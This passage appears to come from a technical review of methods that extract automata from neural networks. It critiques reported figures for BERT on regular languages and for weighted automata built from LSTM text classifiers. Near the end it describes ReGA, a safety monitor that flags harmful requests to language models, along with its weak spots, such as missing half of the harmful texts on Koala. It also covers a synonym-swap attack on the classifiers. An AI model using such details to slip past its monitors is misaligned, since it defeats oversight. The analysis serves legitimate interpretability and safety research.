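Parity has the strangest result in the table. The DFA agrees with BERT on 99.63% of the strings, but the surrogate, from which L* extracted the DFA, agrees with BERT on only 49.94%. Since the DFA differs from BERT on just 0.37% of the strings, it agrees with the surrogate on between 49.6% and 50.3% of them, if all the rates come from the same strings. A successful extraction should bring this figure close to 100%.

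The DFA cannot be the correct two-state machine for Parity, which Adriaensen and Maene recovered in two of three runs, because that machine would agree with BERT on only 50.13% of the strings. More likely, BERT gave nearly every string the same label and the DFA gives all of them that label, though this is only an inference from the numbers. Adriaensen and Maene note that extraction can stop too early at a one-state automaton. But this would not explain the surrogate's score, since a recurrent network should easily learn to imitate a classifier that almost always gives the same answer.

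A reporting error could account for that score. If the surrogate also gave every string the same label, and the value listed as C(T, D) is really C(L, D), the agreement with the true language, then that value would have to be within 0.0037 of BERT's accuracy of 0.5013. The listed value, 0.4994, is within that range. This too is an inference that the published figures cannot confirm. In either case, 0.9963 is no evidence that the method extracted a meaningful rule.

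Where BERT is accurate but imperfect, comparison with the true language is a more demanding test of the DFA. A DFA that describes BERT's own behaviour should agree with BERT more often than the true language does, so C(T, A) should exceed C(L, T). On Tomita 3, C(T, A) is 0.9731 and C(L, T) is 0.9217, so the DFA differs from BERT on only 2.7% of the strings, while BERT mislabels 7.8%. Even if all the differences fell on BERT's mistakes, the DFA would still reproduce about two thirds of those mistakes. This is the best evidence in the experiments that extraction can reveal a network's errors. On D₂, by the same calculation, the DFA reproduces at least 43% of BERT's mistakes, but there are far fewer of them.

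Even the Tomita 3 result is puzzling, because the DFA matches BERT more closely than the surrogate it was extracted from, which agrees with BERT on only 89.95% of the strings. The surrogate may have been reliable on the short strings from which L* builds its automaton and less reliable on longer ones. Without the string lengths or a repeated run, it is hard to tell whether this explanation is right or the result was luck.

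On D₄, Zhang, Wei and Sun describe the extracted DFA as completely correct. It therefore reproduces none of the mistakes BERT makes on 4.4% of the strings, and a reader who took it as a description of BERT would conclude that BERT had learned the language perfectly. The surrogate's agreement with BERT exactly equals BERT's accuracy, as it would if the surrogate had also learned the true language despite training on BERT's labels. If the DFA is correct, its agreement with BERT, C(T, A), should also equal BERT's accuracy, C(L, T). The reported values are 0.9536 for C(T, A) and 0.9557 for C(L, T), a difference of about two strings in 1,000, so the drawing and the table may come from different runs or different strings.

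### Whether large automata are a sign of memorisation

The 2024 paper's main interpretive claim is that when BERT does not fully learn a language, it memorises specific sequences instead of finding the simple rule. Zhang, Wei and Sun cite the size of the extracted automata as evidence. They report DFAs with around 30 states for such languages and show two examples, for Mod 3 and Tomita 3. The smallest correct DFA has three states for Mod 3 and five for Tomita 3.

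Memorisation should produce high accuracy on the training strings and low accuracy on new ones. Zhang, Wei and Sun do not report the two separately, and their formulas use a single dataset for both the training losses and the consistency rate. If the table describes training strings, BERT classified only 48% of them correctly on Mod 3 and had memorised almost nothing. If it describes new strings, the training accuracy needed to support the claim of memorisation is missing. Altabaa and colleagues' Transformers could not fit even their training data on Parity, so a failure to generalise need not involve memorisation.

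The extra states may also come from the surrogate, which labels 35% of the Mod 3 strings differently from BERT. Any irregularity in the surrogate can add states to the DFA, even if BERT doesn't have the same irregularity.

Finally, L* does not tolerate noise, and even a single exception can make the automaton large. The smallest DFA for Mod 3 has three states. If the label of one 26-symbol string is changed, the smallest DFA has 30, because it needs a separate state for each of the string's 27 prefixes (including the empty string and the string itself) in addition to the original three. A large DFA suggests that the surrogate departs from the simple rule, but we can't tell from its size how often or why.

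Zhang, Wei and Sun do not compare state counts across languages, which would be useful. If the DFA for Parity has only one state, as its scores suggest, a Transformer that fails to learn a language does not always yield a large automaton.

Zhang, Wei and Sun also suggest a more general cause, that Transformers lack the kind of state a recurrent network has. A different group, Zhang, Du and colleagues, found evidence to the contrary in Transformers that write out intermediate steps before answering, reported in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025). They found that mainly neurons in the late layers track states, and that the set of neurons for each state identified it with nearly 100% accuracy. They interpret this as an automaton implicit in the network. Writing out steps lets a Transformer build on its own earlier results, much as a recurrent network does.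 BERT classifies each string in a single pass, so their finding is evidence against the general claim about Transformers but does not show what BERT learned.

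## Wei's related work, from recurrent networks to large language models

Zeming Wei and Meng Sun extracted automata from recurrent networks before they worked on Transformers. Those networks classified ordinary English text, whose large vocabulary makes L* impractical. The L* table needs a row for every one-symbol extension of every state, so an automaton with 40 states over 20,317 words would need more than 800,000 rows, each with at least one query to the network. In *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages* (2022), Wei, Xiyue Zhang (not Yihao Zhang) and Sun used clustering instead.

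### Weighted automata for text

A weighted finite automaton (WFA) has a matrix of numbers for each word. Here, the entry in row i and column j of the matrix E_w is the probability of moving from state i to state j on reading the word w. Instead of being in one definite state, the automaton has a probability for each state, and these probabilities form a row vector. The vector v puts all the weight on the start state, each word's matrix updates it in turn, and a final matrix F converts the result into one score per class:

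scores = v · E_w₁ · E_w₂ · … · E_wₙ · F

The class with the highest score is the automaton's answer.

To build the automaton, Wei and colleagues ran the network on its training texts and recorded its output after every word. Each output is a list of class probabilities, such as 80% sport and 20% health. They grouped similar outputs into abstract states with k-means and used each state's average output as its row in F. For each word, they counted how often it took the network from one state to another, and divided each row of counts by its total.

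People can read such a state as "probably sport" or "probably health". But the clusters merge any two situations in which the network gives the same answer now, even if it would react differently to the next word. On Mod 4, an accurate network rejects both 1 and 10, so they would share a cluster, although only 10 becomes acceptable when a 0 is appended. This probably matters less for news titles, where evidence for a topic tends to change the output as soon as the network reads it.

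### Filling the missing rows

A word's matrix has one row for each state, and a row is missing if the word never occurred while the network was in that state. The row total is then zero, and the division fails. Missing rows are rare with two symbols but normal with a natural vocabulary. By Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank, so in a text of N words, m of them distinct, the median word occurs about 2N/(m ln m) times. The news dataset has N = 205,927 and m = 20,317, which gives about 2. A word that occurs twice can fill at most two of the 40 rows in its matrix.

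Filling the missing rows with zeros makes the scores vanish after a few uncommon words. Filling them with equal probabilities avoids this, but the next state then no longer depends on the current one, so the automaton forgets the text so far. Wei and colleagues' own rule relies on two observations, that similar states tend to react alike to a word and that many words leave the network's state unchanged:

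E_w[i, j] = β · (Σₖ e^(−M[i,k]) T_w[k, j]) / (Σₗ Σₖ e^(−M[i,k]) T_w[k, l]) + (1 − β) · δᵢⱼ

T_w[k, j] is the number of times the word led from state k to state j. M[i, k] is the distance between the average outputs of states i and k, and δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. With probability β, the reference rate, the automaton follows the transitions of other states on this word, giving more weight to similar states. Otherwise it stays in state i.

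A second adjustment applies to every row, missing or not:

Ê_w = αI + (1 − α)E_w

I is the identity matrix, which leaves the state vector unchanged, so the automaton ignores each word with probability α. This is meant to preserve context. With α = 0.4, the update from the latest word makes up 60% of the state vector, the update before it 24%, and the one before that 9.6%.

The paper illustrates both steps with three states, β = 0.5 and α = 0.2. Each cell lists the values for moving to states 1, 2 and 3.

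| From state | Counts T | After filling, E | After the context adjustment, Ê |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 0 | 0.25, 0.75, 0 | 0.40, 0.60, 0 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.40, 0.60, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.15, 0.35, 0.50 | 0.12, 0.28, 0.60 |

The first two rows of E are the counts divided by their totals, 4 and 2. The third row is missing, so the example fills it in using the counts from the other two. State 1 is closer to state 3 than state 2 is, so its counts get twice the weight. The weighted sum is 2 × (1, 3, 0) + (1, 1, 0) = (3, 7, 0), and dividing by 10 gives (0.3, 0.7, 0). Half of this is (0.15, 0.35, 0), and the other half of the probability stays on state 3. Ê is E with every entry multiplied by 0.8 and then 0.2 added to each state's probability of staying where it is.

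If the classes are toxic and not toxic, average toxic probabilities of 0.80, 0.31 and 0.90 for the three states would give the two-to-one weights in the example. If the automaton reads the word in state 3, the toxic score would then fall from 0.90 to 0.12 × 0.80 + 0.28 × 0.31 + 0.60 × 0.90, or about 0.72.

Similarity has limited influence in this formula. The distance between two lists of probabilities is at most √2, so even the most dissimilar state gets about a quarter of the weight of an identical one. For a word that occurs only once, the weights cancel out, so in every missing row the automaton moves to the single observed destination with probability β and otherwise stays in its current state.

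### Results on news titles and comments

Wei and colleagues tested the method on two LSTMs. One sorted news titles into seven topics with 81% accuracy, and the other identified toxic Wikipedia comments with 90% accuracy. The table gives the consistency rate between each network and its automaton on the test texts.

| Method | News titles | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros in missing rows | 26% | 57% |
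| Equal probabilities | 60% | 86% |
| Equal probabilities and context adjustment | 71% | 89% |
| Their filling formula | 80% | 91% |
| Their formula and context adjustment | 82% | 92% |
| Their formula, context adjustment and extra texts | 84% | 94% |

They made the extra texts by replacing some words with near-synonyms and others with a marker for unknown words. In their summary, they give the overall gain on news titles as 22%, but the rise from 60% to 84% is 24 percentage points. The 22% figure matches the result without the extra texts.

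The formula clearly beats the simple fillings, but the reason is uncertain. Unlike equal probabilities, it lets the automaton stay in its current state, which alone could explain much of the gain. The context adjustment also makes the automaton stay put more often, and it raises agreement on news titles from 60% to 71% even with equal probabilities. In later tests with β between 0.1 and 0.9, the formula beat equal probabilities only when β was below about 0.7, where the automaton stays put fairly often. A test with β = 0, where the automaton always stays put in a missing row, would show how much the similar states contribute.

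Each automaton agrees with its network more often than the true labels do, so it must reproduce some of the network's mistakes. The news network is wrong on 19% of titles and its automaton differs from it on 16%, so the automaton repeats at least 3 of every 19 mistakes. The automaton for toxic comments repeats at least 4 of every 10.

### Using the automaton to explain the network

Yihao Zhang joined the group for an extended version, *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Language Tasks* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in a journal in 2024. It adds a second measure of agreement, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the class probabilities and not just the winning class. The context adjustment worsens agreement by this measure. On news titles, it raises the divergence from 0.10 to 0.13, even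 though it improves agreement on labels. Someone who needs the network's confidence as well as its label may do better without the adjustment.

The main addition is a way to read the matrices. Written out as one long list, a word's matrix becomes a vector that describes how the word moves the network between states. Wei and colleagues call these vectors transition matrix embeddings. Two words have similar vectors if the network treats them alike in this task, whatever their ordinary meanings. They also compute an influence score for each word and class:

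IS(w) = Σᵢ u(i) Σⱼ E_w[i, j] · (ρ(j) − ρ(i))

Here ρ(i) is the average output of state i, and u(i) is how often that state occurs. The score is the average change in each class probability when the network reads the word. The ten most influential words for Health include "disease", "cancer" and "asthma", but also "crackers", which may reflect a few particular stories. If a word occurs in only one title, its score depends entirely on that title, so a list of influential words is easier to judge when it includes their frequencies.

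Comparing the matrices with GloVe, a standard set of word vectors, reveals words that are close in meaning but affect the network differently. "Exercise" pushes the network toward Health, and "sports" pushes it toward Sport. The network classified "exercise helps her age swimmingly" as Health with a probability of 98.9%. Replacing "exercise" with "sports" changed the classification to Sport, with a probability of 92.7%.

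Wei and colleagues then used such pairs to attack the networks systematically. They used the automaton to find the most influential words in each text, then replaced them with either ordinary GloVe synonyms or synonyms that the automaton's matrices treat differently. The table shows how often this misled the network.

| Replacement | News, one word | News, two words | Comments, one word | Comments, two words |
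|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe synonyms | 17% | 22% | 6% | 11% |
| Pairs from the automaton, stricter on meaning | 34% | 46% | 11% | 23% |
| Pairs from the automaton, looser on meaning | 44% | 59% | 15% | 25% |

This is a useful check on an explanation because it tests the automaton's prediction on the network itself. Some of the increase may still come from the choice of synonyms. The search for pairs that the automaton separates can select a more distant synonym instead of the closest one, and these looser pairs sometimes cause grammatical errors.

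They also found that networks learned faster starting from the transition matrix embeddings than from GloVe or random vectors. However, those embeddings come from a network already trained on the same task, which gives the new network a head start.

### What changed in the 2024 paper

In the Transformer paper, Zhang, Wei and Sun again used an automaton as an explanation and measured success by the consistency rate, but they changed most of the rest of the approach.

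| | 2022 paper | 2024 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Network | LSTM | BERT and two variants |
| Task | news topics and toxic comments | sixteen regular languages |
| Symbols | 20,317 words in the news dataset | one or two |
| Source of the states | k-means on the network's outputs | L* on a recurrent surrogate |
| Automaton | WFA with 40 or 20 clusters | DFA |
| Agreement with the network | 84% and 94% | 69% to 100% |

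They say they avoided weighted automata because these often have many parameters and remain partly opaque. The news automaton, for example, has 20,317 matrices of 40 by 40 entries, or about 32.5 million numbers, whereas a DFA with 30 states and two symbols has 60 transitions. L* also suits formal languages better because it can separate strings such as 1 and 10, which clustering the outputs cannot. But the 2024 method does not replace the earlier one for ordinary text, where L* would again have to handle a vocabulary of thousands of words.

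Zhang, Wei and Sun also thought that the existing methods for weighted automata did not adapt readily to Transformers. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), from a different group, addresses this problem for decoder-only Transformers, the type used in most large language models. The 2024 method trains a surrogate to imitate the Transformer, whereas this one constructs a recurrent network that computes self-attention exactly by keeping running totals. It then approximates that network with a WFA through spectral learning, which uses a table of prefixes and suffixes much like the one in L*, but with numbers instead of yes or no. Another procedure tests whether the automaton matches the original model, which would give users a firmer basis for trusting it than a consistency rate on sample strings. The formal guarantees cover only a restricted Transformer architecture.

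### ReGA, a safety monitor for language models

Wei and Sun used clustering again in their work on large language models. In *ReGA*, Wei, Wu and Sun (2025) describe a monitor that flags harmful requests before the model answers and checks the whole conversation afterwards. The monitor is meant only to separate safe text from harmful text, not to reproduce everything the model does. The final version of the paper appeared in July 2026 at FSE, a software engineering conference.

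Song and colleagues had already built Markov chains from language models, but for general analysis and, by Wei and colleagues' account, with hundreds to millions of states. ReGA needs far fewer because it keeps only the information related to safety. With the default settings, it works as follows:

1. Collect 256 safe and 64 harmful requests, each with and without a matching answer, which makes 640 texts.
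2. Run the language model on them and record the activations in its middle layer. Early layers hold mostly low-level features, and by the late layers the model may already have decided whether to refuse.
3. Use principal component analysis to find the eight directions in which these activations vary most, and describe each activation by its eight coordinates.
4. Group the results into 32 abstract states with k-means. A state's safety score is the share of safe texts among the training texts in its cluster.
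5. Count how often one state follows another as the model reads the safe texts, and convert the counts into probabilities.

The last step produces a Markov chain. To check a new text, the monitor takes the state after each of the text's last m tokens (words or parts of words). It adds up the m states' safety scores and the probabilities of the m − 1 transitions between them, and flags the text if the total is below a threshold. An unusual transition therefore counts against a text even if each state looks safe.

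The default is m = 3, which limits the total to 5, but the worked cases for the Vicuna model use thresholds of 5.34 and 5.27. One of these cases shows a path of five states, so they probably used m = 5. Anyone who reuses the published thresholds should check the value of m first.

ReGA has one 32 by 32 matrix for all tokens, whereas the 2022 automaton has a matrix for each word. Wei and colleagues rule out separate matrices because language models have such large vocabularies. With only 640 training texts, almost every row would be missing. With a single matrix, the chain only describes which states tend to follow which, so the language model has to process the text first. Decoder-only models make this convenient, because each token attends only to earlier ones and its activation stays the same when more text follows. The monitor can therefore get a sequence of states without a surrogate.

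ReGA is closer to the 2022 work than to the Transformer paper. Its reference list includes the 2022 paper, the extended version and the work by Song and colleagues, but not *Automata Extraction from Transformers*. Wei and Sun worked on both ReGA and the Transformer paper, and both papers use a Transformer's internal vectors, but ReGA does not depend on L*, a DFA or the surrogate.

Wei and colleagues tested the monitor on six older open models of about 7 billion parameters. The table gives the AUROC on new texts from the two datasets used for training. AUROC is the probability that a random safe text scores higher than a random harmful one. The last two columns use other datasets and the threshold that gave the best accuracy in training.

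| Model | AUROC, prompts | AUROC, conversations | Harmful texts flagged | Safe texts passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 0.983 | 0.984 | 94% | 96% |
| Llama 2 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 93% | 97% |
| Qwen | 0.998 | 1.000 | 100% | 91% |
| Mistral | 0.998 | 1.000 | 92% | 99% |
| Koala | 0.890 | 0.925 | 53% | 99% |
| Baichuan | 0.985 | 1.000 | 91% | 99% |
| Average | 0.975 | 0.985 | 87% | 97% |

The monitor misses almost half of the harmful texts on Koala. Wei and colleagues attribute this to Koala's weak general ability, which may give it a poorer internal representation of harmfulness. If so, how well the monitor works depends on the model it protects, and users need to test it on each new model.

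False alarms also matter because most requests to a chatbot are harmless. If one text in 1,000 were harmful, a monitor with these average rates would flag more than 30 safe texts for every harmful one it caught. With a more lenient threshold, set at the lowest score of any safe training text, the monitor passes 99% of safe texts and still catches 83% of harmful ones.

Using the transitions as well as the states improves the monitor. On prompts, the AUROC is 0.920 with the state scores alone, 0.865 with the transition probabilities alone and 0.975 with both. It is less clear whether the monitor beats an ordinary classifier. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, ReGA flagged 81% and a small neural network classifier flagged 56%. But the classifier passed slightly more safe chats, 99% against 97%, so a stricter threshold might have narrowed the gap. Wei and colleagues note that the classifier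 judges single activations, while ReGA combines several. A classifier that saw the same last few activations would be a fairer comparison.

ReGA is also harder to read than the automata in the earlier papers. Each state in the 2022 automaton stands for a list of class probabilities, and a small DFA fits on a page. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that people may not be able to tell directly what ReGA's clusters mean. A user can see which states and transitions lowered a text's score and how many of the training texts in each state were safe, but not what the texts in a state have in common.
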